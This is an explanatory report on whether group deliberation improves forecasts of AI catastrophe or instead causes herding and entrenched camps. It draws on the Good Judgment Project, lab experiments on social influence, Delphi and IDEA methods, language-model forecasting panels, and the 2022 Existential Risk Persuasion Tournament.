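# Does team deliberation improve AI-risk forecasts, or does it cause herding and entrenched camps?

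## Why did forecasting researchers come to favor teams?

AI-risk forecasting means estimating the probability of harms from artificial intelligence, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100. To get one number from a group of forecasters, you can collect their estimates separately and combine them statistically, or have the forecasters debate first. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose debate in 2022, when it ran a months-long tournament on existential risks called the XPT. One aim, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, was to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other to change their forecasts. The main reason to expect debate to bring such forecasts together is a series of experiments on geopolitical questions, in which forecasters who talked to each other beat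 forecasters who worked alone.

In this report, deliberation means that forecasters share their estimates and reasons and are then free to revise their estimates. Independent aggregation means combining estimates from people who had no contact with each other, for example by taking the median. Convergence means that the gap between forecasts shrinks, whether or not they become more accurate. Herding means moving toward other people's estimates simply because others hold them, so that one person's error spreads to the whole group.

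The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens.

### Agreement and accuracy in a crowd of three

Suppose three people give 10%, 20% and 60% to an event, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.537. The mean of their estimates is 30%, and its squared error is only 0.49. The difference, 0.047, is exactly the variance of the three estimates. This holds for any set of forecasts $p_i$ with mean $\bar{p}$ and outcome $o$:

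$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 = (\bar{p} - o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

So the average person's error equals the crowd's error plus the spread of opinion. Now let the three talk until they agree completely.

| After discussion | Average individual error | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion (10%, 20%, 60%) | 0.537 | 0.49 |
| All move to 30% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| All move to 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
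| All move to 15% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If everyone moves to 30%, individual forecasts improve on average but the crowd's forecast does not, because anyone could have computed 30% from the original estimates. If the person at 60% knows something the others don't and persuades them to meet at 50%, discussion roughly halves the crowd's error. If the two low forecasters win the argument instead, discussion makes the crowd's forecast much worse. The forecasters agree completely in all three cases, so agreement alone doesn't show whether a forecast is accurate.

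The example also shows how a comparison can make teams look better than they are. When members move their estimates toward the middle, their average error falls, but averaging independent estimates gives the same benefit without any discussion. To show that discussion adds something, a researcher has to compare more than individual scores.

### The Good Judgment Project

Most of the evidence for teams comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament and also ran randomized experiments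 on its volunteers.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, described the first two years and 199 questions. In the first year they randomly assigned forecasters to work independently, to work alone while seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25. Team members could post reasons, criticize each other and share news. They still entered individual forecasts, so nobody had to sign up to a consensus. (The project also varied training in probability, a module of about 45 minutes, and ran prediction markets alongside.)

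The researchers had reasons to doubt that teams would help. Averaging independent forecasts tends to cancel out their errors, and teams can suffer from groupthink and from members who coast on others' work. Showing people the crowd's numbers without any conversation risked what the paper calls mindless "herding".

In the first year, teams still beat the forecasters who saw the crowd's numbers, who in turn beat the independents. This suggests that seeing the numbers alone helps somewhat and that sharing reasons helps further. In the second year, which had no crowd-numbers condition and teams of at most 15, teams again beat independents. The published test statistics imply that the group condition accounted for around 7% of the variation in individual accuracy in each year. The effect is real, but the accuracy of people in teams overlapped a lot with that of people working alone.

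The raw scores give a better feel for the size. Mellers and colleagues summed squared errors over both possible outcomes, so their scores run from 0 to 2. Halving them gives the scale used above. These are second-year averages on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
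| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Among trained forecasters, the team advantage grew from about 5% in the first week to a third by the last. This may be because teams are especially good at spotting and sharing fresh news as a question nears its end. But untrained teams were already 17% better in the first week, so news can't be the whole explanation. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reported that teams beat individuals four years in a row.

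Teams could also be wrong together. One first-year question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the 0-to-1 scale, about what a steady forecast of 15% would get, which was worse than the roughly 0.66 for untrained people working alone. A single surprise doesn't show that the teams reasoned badly, since a low forecast may have been sensible beforehand. But the result is close to the bad case in the three-person example, where confident agreement leads to a worse score when the unlikely thing happens.

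None of these comparisons isolates the effect of conversation, because the people whom the project randomly assigned to teams also got extra instruction in how to keep up standards of evidence and criticize constructively, and they saw their team's standing on a leaderboard. Mellers and colleagues found that team members who commented more were more accurate (correlations of about 0.2), but keener forecasters probably both comment more and forecast better.

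### How much of the gain was more than averaging?

The scores above belong to individuals, so team members may have just moved toward each other, as the three-person example suggests. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers the best available check on this. It splits forecasting error in the tournament data into bias, information and noise.

Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. The researchers recoded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and most groups tended to predict change too often; it occurred about 19% of the time. Information is the part of a forecaster's judgment that varies with what actually happens. Noise is the variation unrelated to the outcome. In the model, an event happens when a hidden quantity $Z^*$ is above zero, and the forecaster acts on a personal reading of it, $Z_0$. Bias is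 $E[Z_0] - E[Z^*]$, information is $\mathrm{Cov}(Z_0, Z^*)$, and noise is $\mathrm{Var}(Z_0) - \mathrm{Cov}(Z_0, Z^*)$. How much fixing one component helps depends on the other two, so the researchers computed each component's contribution under all six possible orders of fixing them and averaged the results.

Thirty days before questions resolved, teaming went with a drop in the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.18 among untrained forecasters and from 0.19 to 0.14 among trained ones. The model divides the improvement as follows, in percentages of the score of people working alone:

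| Source of improvement | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Less bias | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| More information | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Noise reduction accounts for the largest share of the modeled gain from teams, about 60% for untrained forecasters and 45% for trained ones. In a companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Researchers could therefore have achieved a good share of the teams' gain by averaging the forecasts of people working independently.

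The rest is harder to get by averaging, because if everyone overestimates the chance of change, the average does too. Of the project's interventions, only teaming clearly reduced bias, with a probability of at least 99% under the model. Satopää and colleagues suspect this was partly due to the project's instructions, which warned teams about groupthink and told them to second-guess each other. So coached discussion probably added something beyond averaging. How much it added to the crowd's forecast is less clear, because the decomposition compares individual forecasters, not crowds.

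Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared crowd forecasts by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls. In the markets, traders bought and sold contracts on an event, and the price served as the forecast. In the polls, people stated probabilities alone or in teams. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. Team polls beat the market only after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The analysis left out the project's best forecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so their skill doesn't explain the teams' win. However, traders learn from each other by watching the price, so the comparison with markets doesn't test teams against people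 working in isolation.

Statistical methods also contributed much to the project's headline victories. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) put the gain from collaborative teams and markets at roughly 10% over working alone, and the gain from better aggregation at a further 35% over an unweighted average. The baselines differ, so the two percentages aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is wide. The winning algorithm averaged the log odds of the forecasts and then "extremized" the result, pushing it toward 0 or 1 on the theory that a crowd collectively has more information than its average reflects. For the three estimates above, averaging log odds gives about 26%. Doubling the log odds, as an illustration, would lower that to about 11%, which makes the forecast less accurate if the event happens. The project could choose a sensible amount of extremizing because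 it had hundreds of resolved questions to fit it to.

### Superforecasters

At the end of each year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. They were generalists who had earned the title on short-run questions, not subject specialists. The first 60 formed five teams of 12, and the table of second-year scores shows how far ahead they were. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found no regression toward the mean over two years, though one would expect regression if the original rankings had been mostly luck. It concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

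It is hard to credit teamwork for these forecasters' performance because the project selected them for being good. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams.

*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) partly separates the effect of being invited to an elite team from the skill of the forecasters invited. Forecasters who just made the cutoff hardly differed in skill from those who just missed it, so a jump in the next year's accuracy at the cutoff should reflect the invitation rather than the person. The jump was 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035), counting everyone invited, including those who declined. In the same data, ordinary teams were only slightly better than individuals.

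This is good evidence that being on an elite team made people better forecasters. It is weaker evidence that deliberation did, because team members also gained a flattering title, excellent teammates and a reputation to defend. Tetlock and colleagues asked how well the superforecasters would have done without the label, and left the question to future tournaments.

### Scores within months

In all the experiments, forecasters found out whether they had been right. Questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and never longer than 418, and Satopää and colleagues used only questions open for 180 days or less. Forecasters saw their own Brier scores and a leaderboard. In the data that Horowitz and colleagues analyzed, team members could also see each other's accuracy on every closed question, so they could check who had been right before when deciding whom to believe.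 A member who dissented and turned out to be right gained credibility for later discussions.

The project's researchers hoped this feedback would reduce polarization in debates. Tetlock and colleagues argued that tournaments "should accelerate depolarization of probability judgments", but only once the evidence begins to decisively favor one side. They expected people who lost repeatedly in public to reconsider their views. In a debate about AI catastrophe by 2100, participants can exchange reasons, but the main question will still be decades from an answer when they stop.

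## When does discussion spoil a crowd's judgment, and do structured methods prevent it?

Laboratory experiments isolate the effect of conversation better than the Good Judgment Project could. Researchers ask people to estimate a number that the researchers already know, such as the length of a border. They then let people see or discuss each other's answers and check whether the group has moved toward the truth. The results look contradictory, partly because some researchers scored individuals and others scored the crowd.

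### Seeing only each other's numbers

The best-known evidence against letting forecasters influence each other is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of officially registered murders in 2006. They answered each question five times, and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between answers they saw either nothing, the group's average, or a chart of everyone's answers so far. They could not talk to each other, so the experiment tested only very mild influence.

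Many students were wrong by orders of magnitude, and a few huge guesses distorted the ordinary average. The true number of murders was 198, but the average first guess was 838. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean as the crowd's estimate, which reduces the effect of outliers by averaging the logarithms of the guesses. The geometric mean was 174.

When students in groups of 12 saw each other's answers, the spread of their estimates shrank sharply, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to go roughly one estimate further out in each direction from the middle of the sorted list to bracket it. The students became more confident even though their collective answer was hardly any better.

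Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, reanalyzed the data and objected that individual estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that individuals must improve on average when the spread shrinks and the crowd's error stays the same, as they did when everyone in the three-person example moved to 30%. Both sides were right, because seeing the other answers helps a student who has to act on her own estimate but doesn't help a government that can collect all 12 estimates. The government may also assume that the truth lies within the experts' range when the experts have talked themselves into what the reply calls "collective tunnel vision".

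Perhaps the Zurich students would have done better if they had shared reasons as well as numbers. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, gave groups of 8 to 10 undergraduates 90 seconds to discuss each of 16 questions by online chat. Afterward, individual estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the questions. Students who answered twice on their own didn't improve on any. Discussion did not reliably raise confidence, so the overconfidence seen in Zurich isn't inevitable.

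But these tests also scored individuals, so the reply to Farrell applies to them too. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) reanalyzed the chat data by scoring each group's mean, and found that discussion improved the mean in 55% of trials, which is not clearly better than chance.

### Who moves and who stays put

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola looked for conditions in which the crowd itself gets better. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes their 2017 experiment in full. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. Most of them joined networks of 40, where they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own answer twice. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections,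 while in the others one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. The group's mean didn't change significantly when people revised alone, so the gain didn't come just from having a second try. In the networks with a central person, the mean's error fell by 43% when that person's initial estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. Estimates converged about as much in the centralized networks as in the equal ones, so an observer couldn't have used convergence to tell which groups were improving.

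To explain the gain in equal networks, the researchers used a model from the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which each person's new estimate is a weighted average:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha_i x_i + (1-\alpha_i)\,\bar{x}_{N(i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the person's current estimate, $\bar{x}_{N(i)}$ is the average estimate of the people they can see, and $\alpha_i$ is how much they stick to their own view. If everyone has equal connections and the same $\alpha$, the estimates converge without changing the group's mean. With equal connections, the mean moves only when $\alpha$ differs between people.

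Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 90, 150 and 180, for a mean of 140. Each person then moves their guess halfway to the mean, unless they refuse to change it.

| Who refuses to move | New estimates | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 115, 145, 160 | 140 |
| The person at 90 | 90, 145, 160 | 132 |
| The person at 180 | 115, 145, 180 | 147 |

In the experiment, people with larger initial errors made larger revisions (a correlation of 0.41, or 0.25 after allowing for how far they started from their neighbors). The more accurate people therefore pulled the group toward them. In Gürçay and colleagues' chat groups, the member with the best first estimate likewise moved less than the others on three quarters of the questions.

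This is a weak reason to trust discussion, because it applies only when the people who resist changing their minds also tend to be more accurate. People may have a decent sense of how well they can count candies, but it is much less clear that the forecasters who hold most firmly to their views on a question about 2100 are closest to the truth.

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát then compared seeing other people's numbers with talking to them. They put 4,000 people into groups of 20. Half the groups had three minutes of open chat, and the other half saw a list of everyone's answers and revised their own repeatedly. The group's mean answer improved in 54% of the chat groups and 45% of the others, and neither rate was distinguishable from chance. The benefit found in the equal networks did not reappear, although groups again did better when their more accurate members changed their answers less.

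The averages for the chat groups combine two very different results. Discussion improved the group's mean 69% of the time when most members' first estimates lay on the same side of that mean as the truth, but only 40% of the time when most lay on the wrong side. Becker and colleagues think this is because open chat lets one person sway everyone, and that person is more likely to start on the right side if most members do. Consistent with this, groups improved significantly more often when their most talkative member started on the right side. But talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones (a correlation of about 0.05).

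Forecasters can't use this rule to decide whether to talk, because they would need to know the answer to tell which side the majority is on. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the answer. They reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that concentrated influence tends to help when the first estimates include a long tail of very high guesses, and to hurt when they don't. A few wild guesses can badly distort an ordinary mean, and giving one randomly chosen person extra weight reduces their effect. But a researcher could deal with wild guesses more simply by taking the median, without any discussion.

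### Many small conversations

The strongest result in favor of discussion comes from a study of small groups that talked separately. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Averaging everyone's private answers cut the error by 52% compared with individuals. Then 280 groups of five discussed each question for one minute and agreed on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was about 49% more accurate than the average of the whole crowd.

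The researchers compared one crowd estimate with another, so individuals moving toward the middle does not fully explain the gain. If discussion leads one group to a bad answer, the mistake stays in that group, and averaging across groups can still cancel it. The conversations also seem to have produced better answers. Delaware Public Media reported that groups most often said they had "shared arguments and reasoned together", and less often that they had followed their most confident member. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* cites a 2025 follow-up in which Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues credit "collective problem decomposition". To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, a group could estimate the height of one floor and then the number of floors.

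Some people in the audience were unwilling to join a group, so those who did may have differed from the rest. Becker also points out that the researchers had no groups that exchanged written estimates instead of talking, which makes it hard to say how much of the gain needed conversation. The questions were also trivia. Dezecache and colleagues reported in 2022 that small groups outdo individuals and crowds at predicting future events too, but the researchers could check the outcomes of those events.

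### When discussion pushes camps apart

In group polarization, which is a different failure from herding, the whole group shifts further in the direction it already leaned. Around 1970 the psychologists David Myers and George Bishop sorted high-school students by their level of racial prejudice and had them discuss racial issues with students of similar views. Afterward the gap between the high-prejudice and low-prejudice groups was wider. Psychologists usually explain this in two ways, that people in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they're already on and that they want the others' approval.

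A group can polarize and converge at the same time, as its members move closer to each other and further from the other camp. Team composition therefore matters, because a team of like-minded forecasters could agree more after discussion while the overall range of opinion grows.

However, attitudes have no correct answer, and nobody was paying the students to be accurate. On factual questions, the pattern can reverse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study which found that social influence made estimates more accurate and less polarized despite political bias. Questions about AI catastrophe fall in between, because they have a correct answer but no one can reward forecasters for it until the deadline has passed.

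### Delphi and IDEA

Structured methods are designed to let people exchange information without social pressure. The oldest is Delphi, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. As Gürçay and colleagues summarize it, each person first gives a private estimate with reasons. A moderator shares these with the whole group without names. Everyone then revises in private, and the cycle repeats until the group reaches consensus. The moderator usually reports the mean or median of the final answers.

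Some experimental evidence supports anonymity. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found in 1955 that people conformed significantly less when they answered anonymously than when they could see each other, though they still conformed. Anonymous written rounds also stop the most talkative person from taking over, which seems to have been the problem in many of the chat groups.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) allows more conversation. Victoria Hemming and colleagues published a practical guide to it in 2018. Experts first research the question alone and submit private estimates with reasons. They then see how their estimates compare with the others' and discuss the differences with a facilitator, who checks that they all understand the question in the same way and presses them on the evidence. Each expert then submits a second private estimate, and the facilitator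 averages the results. IDEA doesn't require consensus, so an expert who remains unconvinced can still submit a different estimate from the rest.

Delphi has a fairly good record against the alternatives. According to Gürçay and colleagues, Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments found that Delphi beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied in two, and that it usually beat averages of independent estimates. A 2011 experiment by Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong was less favorable. They had 227 people estimate ten factual percentages in face-to-face meetings, Delphi groups, prediction markets or nominal groups (which alternate private work with structured discussion). They found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods, although Delphi did beat a simple average of the participants' earlier estimates.

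Counting wins is weak evidence because it ignores their size and combines studies that ran Delphi in different ways. Older experiments also have design problems. In 1973 David Gustafson and colleagues found that written feedback was no better than independent estimates and talking was better than both. But their groups were very small, and the people working alone answered only once while the groups answered several times, so practice could explain the difference.

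Delphi doesn't prevent the problem found in Zurich, either. The students there gave private estimates, received statistical feedback and revised several times, which is most of the Delphi procedure. They still converged, and the crowd's estimate didn't improve significantly. The main difference was that they didn't share their reasons, which probably matters a good deal. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 study in which Delphi groups that saw reasons as well as numbers were more accurate than groups that saw only numbers. Ending the process at consensus is also risky, because a group can agree on a wrong answer. IDEA doesn't use that rule, but experts who share a mistaken assumption can still all rely on it in their private estimates.

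The organizers of a Delphi or IDEA panel on AI risk could report within weeks how much the panelists' estimates had converged. To find out whether the estimates had also become more accurate, they would need to include questions that resolve sooner.

### When the forecasters are language models

AI forecasters make some of these comparisons cheaper to run. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave groups of three language models 202 questions from a forecasting tournament on Metaculus, all of which had resolved by the time of the analysis. Each model first forecast alone, then saw all three forecasts with their reasoning and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others were three copies of one model. The researchers also varied whether the three models received the same background information or different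 pieces of it.

They scored the group's median forecast before and after the exchange, so the score couldn't improve just because individual models moved closer together. They used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, where lower is better.

| Models | Information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different pieces | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
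| Different | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Identical | Different pieces | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Identical | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Sharing forecasts helped only the mixed groups, and only slightly. The one statistically significant gain is equivalent to assigning about 62% rather than 61% probability to the outcome that occurred. The researchers did not correct for running four tests, and the result would miss the usual corrected threshold (0.0125). The evidence is therefore suggestive at best, and the models are now more than a year old.

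Identical models didn't gain from deliberation, which fits the human experiments. Copies of one model probably share many of the same errors, so reading each other's reasoning does little to correct them. Schneider and Schramm couldn't tell whether deliberation would help more when each forecaster knows something useful that the others don't, because the extra information they gave the models didn't improve forecasts even before the models shared anything. That information came from AI-written summaries of Metaculus comments.

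## What happened when experts and superforecasters debated AI risk in 2022?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked some questions that would resolve within a few years and others about 2100. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and debated them online. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the experts' specialties add up to 80.) The participants wrote more than five million words and finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

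### Four stages

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its design in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They compared notes and could revise.
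3. The organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, whose members debated and could revise again.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of the other teams, and its members could revise one last time.

The first stage therefore produced independent forecasts that could be aggregated, and the other three were deliberation. Participants typically spent dozens of hours across the four stages, according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), a cost-benefit analysis that relies on the tournament's forecasts.

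### What the organizers paid for

For questions resolving by 2024 or 2030, the organizers set money aside and promised bonuses for accuracy. They used a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score is one such rule. If you believe an event has probability $p$ but report $q$, your expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

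which is lowest when $q = p$.

Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for questions about 2100, because few people will try harder today for a small bonus at the end of the century. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already named "slow accuracy feedback" as a reason ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly. The XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants first gave their own forecast, which earned them nothing. They then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer they came.

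The reasoning is that if you expect a skilled group to forecast accurately, your prediction of its forecast should be close to your own forecast. Karger pointed out that this depends on the group. Someone paid to predict what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated question might just say 50%.

Karger and his coauthors had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions with checkable answers. A third simply gave forecasts, another third earned money for accuracy, and the rest earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid group. This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. It's much weaker evidence that the method improves forecasts for 2100, because the superforecasters could share a mistake, and a participant who spotted it would still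 earn more by repeating it.

The organizers also gave cash prizes for persuasion, based on teammates' votes for who had written the most useful comments and explanations. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction". Teammates could tell whether an argument had changed their views, but on questions about the year 2100 they couldn't check whether their new views were more accurate.

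So nobody earned money for the accuracy of their own forecast about 2100, the forecast FRI mainly reported. A participant could have won both the persuasion and the prediction money without changing their mind, by writing well and understanding what the other side thought.

### Where the two groups ended up

These are the final median answers of the AI experts and the superforecasters:

| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
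|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | about 2% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
| Year when advanced AI arrives | 2046 | 2060 |
| Year by which an AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |

The two groups disagreed much less about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. The superforecasters expected advanced AI well within the century but doubted it would transform the economy or kill everyone. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the more worried participants expected rapid progress to continue, doubted that developers could align AI systems with human values, and thought people would deploy dangerous systems anyway. The less worried participants expected progress to slow and had more faith in alignment research and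 regulation.

The superforecasters and the experts both put the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the historical record gives some idea of the frequency, at about 0.004%, so the superforecasters' estimates weren't lower for every risk.

These small numbers may not precisely reflect what people think. FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the researchers showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities, their median dropped to one in 30 million. Follow-up work found that several respondents picked the lowest number on whatever list they saw. The researchers hadn't tried this on the experts or superforecasters, who are presumably more used to small probabilities. But part of the gap between 3% and 0.38% might come from how people turn "very unlikely" into a number,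 which arguing about AI wouldn't change.

### How far the forecasts moved

The organizers had expected deliberation to bring the forecasts together. Avital Morris, writing with FRI in September 2023, reported that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the most divisive questions, including extinction caused by AI. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) found "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament as a whole.

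On AI extinction by 2100 there was some movement, though how much depends on the measure:

| | Before discussion | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio | 12 | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The ratio usually matters more for cost-benefit analysis, because multiplying both probabilities by the same loss leaves an eightfold disagreement about the expected damage.

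Both groups lowered their forecasts, so the experts moved toward the superforecasters while the superforecasters moved away from the experts. A shift like this can shrink the gap without either side persuading the other. Suppose some encouraging news had led everyone to halve their odds of AI extinction. The experts would have gone from 6% to 3.1% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.25%. The gap would have fallen from 5.5 points to 2.8, about as much as it really did, but the ratio between the two forecasts would have stayed about the same. Karger said news about growing attention to AI safety might have reassured the experts. The superforecasters' forecast actually fell by only a quarter, so the ratio did shrink a bit, and persuasion may account for some of that.

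Karger didn't put much weight on the change. It is statistically significant (p < 0.05) only if you treat the forecasts as independent, and the forecasters had spent months reading each other's arguments.

Dropout makes the comparison even harder because 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A median can change just because people leave. If five experts say 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried quit, the median falls from 6% to 2% although nobody has changed their mind. Karger thought the people who left probably wouldn't have changed their forecasts much, but he called the dropout "a big problem" for measuring changes in belief.

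To look for herding, researchers would need to know how the spread of forecasts within each team changed from one stage to the next. The medians Karger gave cover only the start and the end, so they can't show whether the experts lowered their forecasts after talking to other experts, after meeting the superforecasters or after seeing the other teams' numbers. If most of the drop came while the experts were talking only among themselves, the superforecasters' arguments can't have caused it.

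### Why didn't they persuade each other?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) proposed a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament. Forecasters who don't expect embarrassing feedback on their accuracy may look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Two findings were consistent with this. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where events could soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

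Both patterns have other plausible explanations. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate sharply will often make ordinary forecasts for the next two years, because an exponential curve looks nearly flat at first. People also commonly overestimate how much others agree with them, so anyone with an unusual view will tend to misjudge what the group thinks, whether or not the view is right. If the original explanation is correct, it should also apply to the superforecasters, who got no more feedback about 2100 than the experts did.

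The same problem makes the reciprocal scores hard to interpret. Participants who predicted others' views better gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This would favor the low estimates if skill at predicting other forecasters carried over to predicting the world in 2100. But the score partly measures how typical a person's opinion is. The superforecasters also had the advantage of knowing many of their peers. They outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well.

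Several participants blamed the tournament's design. One, commenting on the announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that people could work through such complicated questions in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. Karger read the discussions as they happened and found the quality very uneven. In some, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion ended there. In others, someone pointed out a forgotten fact and the other person revised their forecast.

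Low effort can't be the whole explanation, because FRI reported that few minds changed even among the most active participants. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the debate had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. He thought the organizers had included too many questions and that focusing on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass human level, would have been more productive. Karger similarly said he would now ask fewer questions and give the arguments more structure. FRI tried this the following year in a smaller study of AI alone.

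McCluskey also thought that many superforecasters knew too little about machine learning. They suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The experts were poorly placed to fill the gap, since only 32 of the 169 participants specialized in AI and about half the experts dropped out. But this is a better explanation for why the superforecasters weren't persuaded than for why the experts didn't change their views more, since the experts could hardly have stayed worried because they knew too little about AI.

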